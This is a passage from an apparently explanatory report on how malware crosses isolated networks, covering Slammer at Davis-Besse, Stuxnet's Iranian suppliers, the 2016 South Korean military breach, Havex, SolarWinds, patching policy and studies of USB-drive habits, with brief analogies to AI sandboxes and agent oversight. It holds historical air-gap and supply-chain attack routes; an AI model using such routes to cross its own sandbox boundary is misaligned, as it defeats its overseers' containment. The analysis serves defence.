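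The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, told plant operators in a notice that the firewall already blocked the kind of traffic that the worm, known as Slammer, used to spread (NRC, 2003). But one of FirstEnergy's consultants supplied an application that ran on a server, and reached that server over a T1 line, a dedicated data connection that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. On 25 January Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company and spread over the line into FirstEnergy's corporate network, and from there to the plant.

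The worm generated so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate with one another. They began to slow down in the morning. At 4:50 p.m. the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the condition of the reactor, went down and was out for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed at 5:13 p.m. and was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes. FirstEnergy shut down the server to clear the worm, then installed the missing security patch and reconnected the server.

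People disagreed about how serious this was. The NRC acknowledged that the failures had burdened the operators, but did not consider the event significant because the worm had not affected the systems that control and protect the reactor. In its press release, the NRC (2003) said its rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data out. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that the display also had an analogue backup, which kept working.

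Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, thought this was complacent. His letter to the NRC's chairman (Markey, 2003) suggested that the display existed because monitoring equipment had failed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and doubted that future worms would be "polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The NRC was right about the day itself, since the reactor had no fuel in it. Markey was concerned about a plant in operation, where operators dealing with an accident might have had to fall back on the analogue display. The stricter isolation around the safety systems had held, but the FirstEnergy staff who relied on the firewall had been wrong about what it covered.

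In February 2002, almost a year earlier, the NRC had issued an order clearly warning its licensees, including FirstEnergy, about outside connections that bypassed their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers about it. The engineers also did not know about the security patch, which Microsoft had released in July 2002.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the line. Poulsen, citing the NRC's notice, wrote that it was the plant's computer engineers. The notice doesn't say that, but it does say that the consultant set up the connection at FirstEnergy's corporate site, which suggests that the IT staff, who had the order, were better placed to find it. Markey's letter repeats the version in which the line stayed because nobody had told the plant's engineers. The published documents don't settle the matter, and FirstEnergy may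 well never have settled it either. Unrecorded links like this also occur outside nuclear plants, and a connection between two networks also played a part in the South Korean military breach described in the next section.

Afterwards FirstEnergy began to document every external connection to its internal network. It also installed a firewall between the corporate network and the plant, which filtered incoming data to the same standard as the corporate firewall, and set up a process for reviewing security patches and installing them within a reasonable time. The new firewall is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it would help even if someone opened another unrecorded connection.

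The NRC told Markey that FirstEnergy had not violated its requirements. Chris Wysopal of the security company AtStake concluded that the guidelines "must be totally wrong", according to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*. The NRC had also been slow to learn of the infection. A spokesman told reporters that "we heard about it through the grapevine", although Poulsen mentions that a FirstEnergy official emailed the regulator about it in April. The NRC notified other plants at the end of August, seven months after the infection. Until then, their operators had the general order of February 2002, but no notice from the NRC that a worm had reached a plant through such a line.

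### Stuxnet and the suppliers of Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz, is the most famous breach of an isolated system. Security companies have traced it precisely to a handful of Iranian businesses, but nobody has published comparable evidence of how it got from those businesses into the plant.

The tracing was possible because each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. In February 2011 Symantec announced that it had collected 3,280 different samples, which together recorded about 12,000 infections, and that all of these led back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had targeted three of the organisations once, one twice and one three times, between June 2009 and May 2010. Symantec did not name the organisations.

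For Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), the company's researchers spent two years collecting more than 2,000 files and identifying the business behind each network name.

| Organisation, as identified by Kaspersky | Business | First infected in each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic Engineering | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
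| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | Development and manufacture of centrifuges | May 2010 |

The last identification is the least certain, because the network name also fits another company under sanctions, Kala Naft, but the pattern is clear without it. Kaspersky describes all five companies as working on industrial control systems in Iran. Someone trying to get a program into a plant with no internet connection would naturally look for companies whose engineers and files went in and out. Kaspersky thinks the attackers targeted these companies to reach the isolated plant, and judges that the approach "was probably successful".

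On this account the contractors were victims as well as carriers, and Kaspersky's evidence suggests that they had little chance of noticing. The first computer known to be infected, at Foolad Technic, was named "KASPERSKY", apparently because it ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. The attackers infected it in 2009 and again in 2010. Researchers did not discover the worm until 2010, so a scan at the gate of Natanz before then would probably have found nothing. The first infection came only hours after the attackers had finished that version of the worm. Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB drive as the way into Foolad Technic. A drive may still have carried the worm onward from there.

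The records show the worm moving from one company to another. One of Behpajooh's computers seems to have been a laptop that joined the office network only occasionally. A month after the attack of March 2010, the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to one that Kaspersky attributes to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and within two or three months it had reached thousands of machines. Kaspersky doesn't say what business the two companies had with each other. Still, this is evidence that an infection at an automation firm could reach a large industrial plant, though this plant made steel.

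The worm's route into Natanz is inferred. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky identified an engineer who carried it in, the job that person had come to do, or any check that the guards skipped. In the records available to Kaspersky, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed did not spread beyond those companies. In 2014 Kaspersky was still unsure whether the intended target was Natanz or Iran's other enrichment plant, at Fordow. The damage is also less certain than in the other cases. IO+, a Dutch technology site, puts it at nearly a thousand centrifuges. There is no reliable figure for the recovery time, and estimates of the delay to the whole nuclear programme range up to several years.

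The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a quite different account of how the malware got in, which it has since revised. In the first version, as reported in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer. The engineer visited Natanz several times as a technician, collected information about its computers and, around September 2007, took the virus in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch part in the operation.

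In January 2024 the newspaper changed its account of who the engineer was. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) summarises the new version, which names the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD had recruited him in 2005. The newspaper investigated for two years and drew on dozens of people involved, including 19 from the Dutch services. Van Sabben had died in a motorcycle accident near Dubai about two years after the operation, so the reporters could not ask him about the story.

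The sources are numerous, but they are intelligence officers describing a secret operation, and the newspaper had already had to correct the central fact. Specialists have questioned some of the details. In one version, the malware entered Natanz with a water pump, but SecurityWeek quotes Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, as objecting that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Summaries of the report also differ on the date, and Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* gives 2008. A record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, shows that its intelligence committee met two ministers about the "alleged" involvement on 18 January 2024 and saw no reason to ask anything further, neither confirming nor rejecting the story.

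The two accounts are compatible because they concern different years. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told IO+ that the operation used at least two variants, and that the first required physical access to the complex, possibly by van Sabben. Symantec's and Kaspersky's findings about the five companies concern versions from 2009 and 2010, and Kaspersky explicitly excluded the earliest known version. The Volkskrant's 2019 report also described both an agent in 2007 and a later release through five Iranian suppliers. Most likely, then, a recruited agent took in an early version and the attackers later used unwitting contractors. The evidence for the agent is testimony. There are technical records for the contractors, but they don't trace the malware into the plant.

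Only the contractors belong to the subject of this report. Unlike them, van Sabben was not an unwitting insider, because he had agreed to work in secret for a foreign intelligence service against the people who let him in. He did so without knowing the full plan. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports, from the investigation, that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or the nature of the virus.

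### Who answers for what a contractor brings in

In every case except that of the recruited agent, someone with a legitimate role brought malware in, or opened the way for it, while doing ordinary work. Nobody seems to have aimed the malware at the power plant, TSMC or Davis-Besse. Crimeware, WannaCry and Slammer were all circulating widely and happened to reach these sites through a contractor or a new machine. Operators of such sites need protection from a weapon like Stuxnet much less often than from common malware, which ordinary scanning and patching stop fairly well.

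None of the operators effectively inspected what was coming in, but they failed in different ways. TSMC's staff skipped its scan. FirstEnergy had a sound firewall, but the consultant's line bypassed it. ICS-CERT does not say what the power company required. The guards at Natanz may have inspected everything they saw without any means of recognising the worm. Successful inspections rarely become public, because a plant that finds a virus on a technician's drive at the gate has no reason to announce it.

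The operator bears most of the loss. The American power company waited three weeks for its plant to restart, and TSMC absorbed the US$85 million loss itself. Its finance chief, Lora Ho, said insurers covered only losses from the theft of customers' personal data. The suppliers and contractors did not publicly report paying anything. A contractor wants to keep its customers, but it has less to lose from an infected USB drive than the plant does, and it may visit so many plants that it never learns which ones it infected.

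Operators try to correct this with contracts. Under TSMC's service agreements, outside providers must meet its confidentiality and internet security requirements, but the company warns investors in its annual report that some may not fully comply. A contract lets the operator blame the contractor after a breach, and may make the contractor more careful, but it doesn't detect viruses as they arrive. Only the operator can see everything entering its systems, so it makes sense for the operator to be responsible for checking it, whatever the contractor has promised.

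Operators may reasonably object that they don't understand a supplier's machine well enough to inspect it, and that scanning or altering the control computer could break it or end the supplier's support. They brought in the contractor because of this same dependence. TSMC already had an isolated system for scanning new equipment, which suggests that a large company can manage the difficulty. A small utility with one turbine and no security staff would have more trouble, and might have to ask the supplier to do the scan on site while someone watches.

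Giving the job to "the operator" is also too vague, as Davis-Besse showed. FirstEnergy received the regulator's order and its IT staff acted on it, but the consultant's line stayed in place. AI developers that hire outside specialists, such as the testing firm Irregular, similarly have to divide responsibility for a boundary that staff at both companies can change. A named person has to know about each contractor's connection before the contractor plugs anything in, and have the authority to close it.

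## Software updates from trusted suppliers

An operator that keeps contractors and their laptops out of the building may still depend on the contractors' employers for software updates. Few things cross a boundary as easily as an update, because staff expect it and are usually told to install it promptly. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its target through a supplier's product or update. Such attacks hit buyers of industrial equipment in 2014, the South Korean military in 2016 and customers of the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. The victims' systems varied widely in how isolated they were.

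### How an update reaches an isolated machine

Suppose the manufacturer of a dental practice's X-ray computer finds a fault in the computer's imaging program. Its programmers correct the source code, the text that people write and read, and an automated build system turns that text into the file that customers install. The manufacturer then adds a digital signature to the file. At this stage the practice is trusting the programmers to be honest and competent, and trusting a build system it will never see.

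The X-ray computer has no internet connection, so someone at the practice downloads the update on the front-desk computer. The practice then has to trust that the website delivered the file the manufacturer put there, and that the front-desk computer, where staff open email from strangers all day, did not alter it.

The front-desk computer can then verify the update's signature and scan the file for viruses. The signature check depends on the manufacturer having kept control of its signing key, and the virus scan depends on the antivirus company having seen the malware before.

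The file then has to cross the gap. A small practice would use a USB stick and trust both the stick and the person carrying it. The technician who infected an American power plant in 2012 was carrying updates on a USB stick. A large organisation is more likely to use a relay server, which fetches updates from outside and distributes them to hundreds or thousands of machines, much as the package service in OpenAI's sandbox supplied software components. The relay saves staff from carrying updates to each machine, but every machine that takes updates from it has to trust it.

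Finally, someone installs the update. Installers often run with administrator privileges because they have to replace parts of the existing software, so the practice gives the file wide control over the X-ray computer, relying on the earlier checks. Careful handling on the way can protect the file from tampering, but it doesn't remove malicious code that was already there when the file left the manufacturer.

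### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the supplier's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The customer's computer works out the hash of the file it received and checks it against the signature using a matching public key, which can't make signatures. If anyone has changed even one character since the file was signed, the check fails. A certificate from a recognised issuer connects the public key to the supplier's name.

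A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed this exact file, but checking the signature doesn't involve examining what the program does. CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an advisory for the industrial sector from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the benefit modestly, saying that signing helps to detect tampering and assure customers that the software came from the vendor.

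A malicious file can pass a signature check if it was already malicious when the supplier signed it, or if an unauthorised person used the supplier's signing key. South Korea's National Cyber Security Center described a case of altered installers in 2024. According to Cybersecurity Reads (2024), a security blog, the installers carried a valid certificate from D2Innovation, a Korean defence company, which effectively got them past antivirus checks. The malware stole saved passwords and other data from construction companies, public institutions and local governments. Checking the signature would have correctly shown that it was valid, but not that the file was safe.

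### South Korea's military network in 2016

The South Korean military keeps its internal network separate from the one it uses for the internet. Its computers ran antivirus software from a private company, which the Wall Street Journal identified as Hauri, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Investigators later found that hackers had got into the supplier's network in 2015, according to The New York Times' *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean Military Plans, Lawmaker Says* (2017). Military prosecutors concluded that the hackers had gathered certificates and the antivirus program's source code from that network, according to Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*. They then broke into the defence ministry's antivirus relay server.

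That server was on the internet side, and about 20,000 military computers were reportedly connected to it. In August 2016 the hackers used it to infect some of them. Losing control of an antivirus server is particularly dangerous because computers accept its files as protection.

The infection could spread beyond the computers that were already online because the two networks were joined at the Defense Integrated Data Center, where information from the army, navy and air force comes together. Investigators said someone had linked them by mistake during maintenance. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of the National Assembly's defence committee, called it "a ridiculous mistake". "They should have removed the connector jack immediately after maintenance work," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Business Insider.

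The malware reached 3,200 computers, 2,500 of which had never been isolated. The other 700 were connected to the intranet, which was not isolated while the connector was in place, although the computers' owners believed it was. One of the infected computers belonged to the defence minister, Han Min-koo.

*South Korea Cyber Command Hacked via "Vaccine Routing Server"* (Arsene, 2016) reports that in early October 2016 the authorities said the attack had affected no intranet computers and that they did not believe any information had been stolen. ("Vaccine" is the usual Korean term for antivirus software.) By December the ministry had admitted that the malware was on the intranet. The Arab Times reported that military investigators still maintained that nobody had stolen the information saved on the data centre's server, though the ministry acknowledged losing some classified material.

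In October 2017 Rhee told reporters that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data. The data included nearly 300 confidential documents of a lower classification and wartime plans drawn up with the United States, among them a plan to remove the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. A year after discovering the breach, the military had still not identified nearly 80% of the data, or about 190 gigabytes.

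These figures come from Rhee, and a ministry spokesman refused to comment on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*, an entry in a public list of cyber incidents, states that South Korean officials "confirmed" the theft of more than 200 gigabytes, which is stronger than what the ministry said at the time. But Rhee was in a good position to know, because he belonged to the governing party and sat on the committee that oversees the military.

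South Korea blamed North Korea because some of the internet addresses used in the attack were in Shenyang, a Chinese city from which North Korean hackers had worked before, and because the malware resembled theirs. According to IBTimes UK, a North Korean state website replied that skilled hackers would hardly have used addresses that gave them away. Whoever carried out the attack did not need a spy at the data centre to install the connector.

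Accounts differ on why the networks were joined. The ministry blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", according to Softpedia's *South Korea's Military Network Hacked by North Korea*. Under the military's rules, staff could connect a system to the internet only if it held no classified information, and had to remove all data when they finished. In October 2017 the government sued two of its suppliers, the network contractor and the antivirus company, for 5 billion won. It alleged that they had connected two servers that should have been separate, and had failed to report the intrusion even after the police told them about it.

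Choe and Lee, in *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment*, give another explanation, a flaw in the product that linked the ministry's networks. In that case the link was deliberate, and the remedy would be a patch rather than an inspection for connectors that technicians forgot. The forgotten connector has better support, since both the investigators and Rhee described a mistake during maintenance, whereas Choe and Lee mention the flaw only briefly as an example. The explanations could also overlap if the contractor built a link for maintenance and nobody was clearly responsible for removing it.

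The government lost its case in August 2020 and received no compensation. Choi does not report the court's reasons, so it is unclear from the ruling who joined the networks. If true, the allegation about the police warning is the most troubling part of the case. Customers who accept updates automatically depend on the supplier to tell them quickly about a break-in, but the supplier may be reluctant to do so for fear of losing them.

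For the intranet, the connector mattered more than the antivirus server. Without the connector, the hackers would still have infected computers on the internet side, a serious but much more ordinary breach. As with the consultant's data line at Davis-Besse, people relied on a separation that routine work had undone. In *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security*, Park and Kim, an official at army headquarters, warn against "blind faith" in the internal network (Kim and Park, 2017). They recommend tighter control of the military's outside contractors and of the points where its networks meet.

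Putting that into practice seems to have been slow. In May 2020, Asia Economy's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses* reported that inspectors of defence information systems had trouble spotting weaknesses because they had no standard checklist. Using a checklist is a good way to find problems such as a forgotten cable between two networks.

### Havex and the makers of industrial equipment

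The hackers in the South Korean case had to break into a ministry server, but in the Havex campaign, which became public in June 2014, customers downloaded the malware themselves from their suppliers' websites.

Havex was a program that gave its operators remote access to infected computers. It spread partly through email, but the attackers also replaced genuine installers with infected versions on the websites of at least three makers of industrial control products, in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium. Two of the companies supplied software for managing industrial systems remotely and the third made high-precision industrial cameras, according to a researcher at the security company F-Secure cited in Help Net Security's *Havex malware targets ICS/SCADA systems*.

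An engineer could install Havex without breaking any rule by downloading the right product from its manufacturer's website. The manufacturers did not know they were distributing it. The attackers had got in through weaknesses in the software that ran the websites, so even a company that wrote its product carefully could offer customers a malicious copy.

Once installed, Havex listed the control equipment it could find on the network. ICS-CERT found nothing in the versions it analysed that could control or change that equipment, but in its tests Havex intermittently crashed several common industrial communication programs, which could have interrupted a plant that relied on them. Symantec found the most victims in Spain, followed by the United States, France, Italy and Germany. In 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russian state hackers.

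CISA does not state whether any of the victims' networks were isolated. The known infections were probably on machines with some route to the internet, because Havex took its instructions from an outside server. An engineer might well have carried one of the altered installers to an isolated plant, where Havex could still have listed equipment and caused crashes. No public record shows that this happened, but the plant would have been unlikely to find out.

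A signature would have helped here, because the attackers swapped the files after the manufacturers had finished them. The advisory recommends signing code. For manufacturers that don't, it recommends comparing the files on their public servers with hashes from their own secure stores, and giving customers the hashes so they can do the same. It also suggests scanning the public files for viruses. Most of the 16 common antivirus products that ICS-CERT tried detected Havex, though ICS-CERT tested them after researchers had identified the malware. A daily comparison of hashes takes very little work and would have caught the substitution even before any antivirus company had heard of Havex.

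### SolarWinds

Attackers altered Orion, the SolarWinds software that organisations use to manage their networks, inside the company's automated build system. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers did not modify the stored source code, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. A signature added after the build would have covered the malicious code too. Comparing the hash of the file on the website with that of the company's own copy would not have revealed the change either, because the two would have matched.

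*SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response*, by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, dates the start of the campaign to September 2019 and attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But SolarWinds found signs that the attackers had been inside its systems since January 2019 or earlier, at least nine months before a trial run that October. The company released the altered versions between March and June 2020. The public learned of them in December, when Reuters reported that suspected Russian hackers had used the updates to break into several US government agencies, including the Treasury and Commerce departments. Russia denied any involvement.

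People often give the number of victims as 18,000, which is far too high. The company's figures shrink quickly from its whole customer list to the organisations that the attackers actually broke into:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | 300,000 |
| Orion customers that the company notified | About 33,000 |
| Customers that downloaded an affected version | Up to 18,000 |
| Customers that installed one | Unknown, but fewer than downloaded it |
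| Customers hacked through it | Fewer than 100 |

In December 2020, SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers "may have had an installation" of the affected products, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. Five months later, the company explained that the figure came from its download records and that some of those customers had never installed the update. It has not published a count of those that did.

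On these figures, the attackers broke into fewer than one in 180 of the customers that downloaded the update. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, and it estimated this one from a sample of DNS data, which records the internet addresses that computers look up. But the company said that government and independent estimates were consistent with its own. The low ratio also makes sense for spies, who had no use for most of the organisations that ran Orion and would have raised their risk of discovery with each extra intrusion.

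All the customers that the attackers hacked in this way had Orion on a server with internet access, because the malicious code had to contact the attackers before they could use it. SolarWinds says that customers who installed the update on a server without internet access could not have been affected. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* describes these customers as having "air-gapped networks", which may overstate their isolation, because a server without internet access can still share a network with office computers that have it. Nobody has published how many servers without internet access received the update, or how many of those were on air-gapped networks.

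The word "affected" also needs some care, because those customers had installed the attackers' code on a machine that managed their network. Their isolation didn't keep the code out, but it prevented the attackers from using it, much as it probably limited the ordinary malware at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant. This is good evidence for blocking outgoing connections from any server that doesn't need them, even on a network with no air gap.

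SolarWinds has since started making each build in three separate environments with different login details and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice. This covers the one step in the update process that customers cannot check, although they have to take the company's word that it is done properly.

### Whether to patch an isolated system

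After SolarWinds, an operator might reasonably wonder whether to update an isolated system at all. Customers who never installed the altered version were safe, and every update crosses the boundary again. A control computer that has done the same job for ten years seldom needs new features, and its isolation already blocks most attackers who would exploit an old weakness.

ESET, by contrast, recommended keeping air-gapped systems updated at all times after it reviewed the 17 known families of malware built to cross air gaps, SecurityWeek reports. Many of those tools relied on weaknesses in older parts of Windows, and Microsoft has fixed about a dozen weaknesses of one common type over ten years. A machine without the fixes stays open to malware that has been publicly known for years. ESET also found that most of the tools seemed to fall out of use soon after researchers exposed them. It suggested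 that the attackers had probably abandoned them, but that antivirus software on isolated machines might also have been too out of date to detect them.

After Havex, ICS-CERT told operators of industrial plants to keep control networks behind firewalls, isolate them from the business network, and keep up with patches. It particularly stressed patching computers that offer services to the internet. For antivirus updates, it told operators to follow the control system maker's recommendations, and it reminded them to assess the effects of any defensive measure first. Operators can therefore reasonably patch an isolated turbine controller later than a public web server, but they still need to patch it eventually.

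The public record supports updating. Old and widely known malware caused the incidents at TSMC and Davis-Besse, and up-to-date software would have prevented much of the trouble. The South Korean case is the only one with good public evidence that hackers used a supplier's update system to steal secrets from a network that was meant to be isolated, and those hackers also needed a forgotten connector. The record is probably skewed, because an operator is much more likely to notice a noisy worm than a malicious update written by a careful spy. Even so, an operator who refuses all updates avoids a rare danger but stays exposed to known malware, which is common.

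Some operators may prefer to wait a few weeks or months before installing an update, in the hope that someone else will discover anything wrong with it. Waiting does little harm when the system is well isolated, and it works if the discovery is quick. But no single waiting period would have protected against both the altered versions of Orion and the Slammer worm at Davis-Besse. The Orion versions had been out for between six and nine months when the warning came, so a customer who waited three months would have installed them anyway. Waiting nine months would have been long enough, but Microsoft had released the patch for the weakness that Slammer exploited only six months before the worm reached Davis-Besse, so a plant that waited nine months would not yet have installed it.

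Delaying an update also works only if others install it sooner, on connected machines where security companies might notice problems. Isolated operators can fairly let others go first because they face fewer attackers while they wait, but if the whole industry waited three months, it would mostly discover problems three months later.

Staging means installing an update on one or two test machines and watching them before installing it everywhere. It is a good way to find updates that break things. An operator who had tried an altered installer on a test system in 2014 might have noticed the crashes that ICS-CERT saw in its own tests of Havex. Staging is a much weaker defence against code designed to avoid detection. For example, the malicious Orion code went unnoticed for months on the networks of organisations with large security teams. Staging also requires a spare copy of the system and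 someone to watch it, and an operator without these may have to rely on the manufacturer's tests.

Setting the delay by type of update therefore makes more sense than having one rule for everything. Antivirus updates, and fixes for weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, should go in quickly after the checks. New features can wait or stay out altogether. Someone also needs the authority to make exceptions. After the malicious code came to light in December 2020, SolarWinds issued a quick fix and promised a further update to replace the compromised component, SecurityWeek reported. The remedy was another update from a company whose updates customers had just learned they could not trust, but a strict three-month delay would have kept the attackers' code in place until March.

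## Why people carry things across the boundary

Public accounts of a breach usually describe the malware in far more detail than the person's reasons for letting it in. Nobody seems to have published an interview with whoever carried agent.btz into the US military's classified network, or with the Japanese soldier whose drive nobody scanned. But researchers have studied how people treat USB drives and security rules in ordinary workplaces, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has measured how its customers supervise AI agents. Nearly all of this work concerns connected computers, so it is only indirect evidence about isolated ones.

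### The dropped-drive experiment

Security professionals had long told stories about people plugging in USB drives they had found. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested these stories at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016). In the last week of April 2015, eight students left 297 drives around the campus, in car parks, corridors, classrooms and lobbies, and on pavements. They checked that nobody was watching before dropping each drive.

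Some drives had keys attached or a label with a return address, to appeal to people's kindness. Others were labeled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", to appeal to their self-interest, and the rest had no label. The files looked like documents and photos but were web pages. When someone opened one on a computer with internet access, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded that the file had been opened. Nothing on the drives ran by itself, so the researchers could not detect a drive that someone plugged in without opening a file.

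People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 of them (45%), so the researchers estimated that people had plugged in between 45% and 98% of the drives. The upper figure is too high, because they also reported that 36 of the drives people returned had never been connected to a computer. Excluding those lowers the maximum to about 86%. Someone opened the first drive within six minutes, and the median time to opening was 6.9 hours. A security team that heard about the drives the next morning would have been too late for more than half of the opened drives.

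The web pages invited finders to take a paid survey, which produced 62 valid responses. Of the respondents, 68% said they had plugged in the drive because they wanted to return it, and 18% said they were curious. Two people admitted that they wanted to keep it. Respondents had a reason to say they meant to return the drive, since they had just learned that they were part of an experiment. Finders' behaviour only partly supports that answer. Of the 33 consenting finders whose drives held personal files, 14 first opened the owner's résumé, a sensible place to look for contact details, but 13 first opened the holiday photos.

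People opened files on 29% of the drives with a return address and 45% of the unlabelled ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense, because a finder who has the owner's address doesn't need to search the drive for it.

Most respondents (68%) took no precautions. Ten scanned the files with antivirus software, and five used a computer they were willing to lose. One of these explained, "I sacrificed a university computer," which protected the finder's own laptop but put the university's machine at risk. A few finders used an offline computer, which the researchers considered a reasonable precaution. That is reasonable at home, but in an isolated plant the offline computer may be the one that controls the turbine.

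The finders knew about as much about computers as other people at the university. They were also more cautious than the general public in every area the survey covered except recreation. It would be hard to pick out such people in advance and keep them away from a control room.

A campus is very different from an isolated site, however. Nearly all the respondents were students, and the method could not have detected a drive plugged into an air-gapped computer, because the computer could not have loaded the image. Two less formal tests elsewhere found rates of 37% and 17%, so 45% is not a general figure. More importantly, none of the breaches described so far is known to have started with a drive that someone found on the ground. Where the purpose is known, people were using drives to get a job done. The experiment is good evidence that people don't see a USB drive as dangerous, but it doesn't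 explain why an employee would choose one over an approved way of moving files.

### Security rules that compete with work

Research on that question goes back to Anne Adams and Angela Sasse's 1999 paper on passwords, "Users Are Not the Enemy". According to *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020), they found that people got around password rules because they had little motivation to follow them and understood the threats poorly. Organisations had tended to treat such people as the problem. Later researchers concluded from this work that hard-to-use security measures protect an organisation badly, because they lead to mistakes and workarounds.

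For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on how much of a burden compliance would be and how much good it seemed likely to do. From the interviews, the researchers developed the idea of a compliance budget, the limited time and effort a person will put into security. Every password change and access form uses up some of it. Once it runs out, the person starts looking for ways around the rules, including rules that are sensible and easy to follow. A plant that makes its engineers change six passwords a month may therefore get less cooperation when it asks them to scan their USB drives.

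The budget is a useful way to think about the problem, but nobody can measure how much of it an employee has left, and 17 interviews is a small sample. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) had more data for *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, which drew on 126 interviews at a major energy company and a survey of 1,256 people. In the interviews they analysed, 53% of employees said they had used personal, unencrypted USB drives to share data they considered sensitive, because these were quicker and easier to use than the company's encrypted ones. Some employees had little choice because the company's drives were too small for their files.

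These employees knew they were breaking the rules. They thought about security, but mainly about the danger of losing the drive, so some wiped it straight after use. They rarely considered that a drive might bring malware in. For an isolated system this is the more serious gap in their knowledge, because wiping a drive after use does not clean a computer it has already infected.

The survey asked what people would do if a group had to share files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them and new permissions took about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. Respondents rated this the second most serious of the breaches listed, at four out of five. In their comments, most described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility.

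In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) studied what people do when they can't or won't follow the official rule. Many of the 118 employees had made up their own security measures, which seemed adequate to them but often weren't. One copied files with an unencrypted drive and then deleted them, "which isn't perfect but it's quicker". Another described a colleague who waited about four months for access to the company's systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and was about to leave when the access came through. One employee complained that "you never get anywhere" after warning the company about memory sticks.

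The two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence, because the categories in the first came from an earlier analysis of the same interviews, according to the second. The interviewees were volunteers, and their examples came mostly from office work. An engineer who services an isolated turbine may be more careful than someone in marketing. But the engineer also has deadlines, and the approved way into an isolated system is usually slower than the way into an office network.

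### How a sensible choice for one worker can be a bad one for the plant

A slow approved route can set an engineer's interests against the plant's. In an invented example, an engineer has to move a settings file from an office computer to an isolated turbine controller. The approved route is to borrow an encrypted drive from the security office, fill in a form and wait for someone to scan the file, which takes three hours. Using the engineer's own drive would take five minutes.

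Suppose also that one in 10,000 transfers on a personal drive brings in malware that stops the plant, at a cost of $5 million, and that the approved route prevents this. The risk then costs the company an average of $500 per transfer on a personal drive. Three hours of the engineer's time cost it only $150, so the company is better off if the engineer waits.

The engineer makes one such transfer a week, or 50 a year, and so would cause an infection about once in 200 years. Even if an infection meant certain dismissal and cost the engineer $100,000, the expected loss would be only $10 per transfer. Waiting means losing three hours every week and explaining to a manager why the turbine isn't ready. For the engineer, using the personal drive is the sensible choice, and every uneventful transfer makes it look more sensible. But if the company has 40 engineers who all reason this way, they make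 2,000 transfers a year, and the plant can expect an infection about every five years.

Threatening to dismiss the engineers for any use of a personal drive might change their minds if they believed the threat, but often they would be right not to believe it. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to enforce this.

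Making the approved route faster would work better. If the company put a scanning station beside the controller and cut the process to ten minutes, using a personal drive would save the engineer only five minutes. The company would also save most of the $150.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-10,000 risk. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the risk would cost only $50 per transfer, and the company would be spending $150 to avoid it. The shortcut would then be better financially for both the engineer and the company. The researcher Cormac Herley has similarly argued that users who reject security advice can be economically rational. No real plant knows its risk with any confidence. Engineers who have carried drives for years without trouble will tend to guess low, and security staff, who hear mostly about the failures, will tend to guess high.

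### Approving an AI agent's requests

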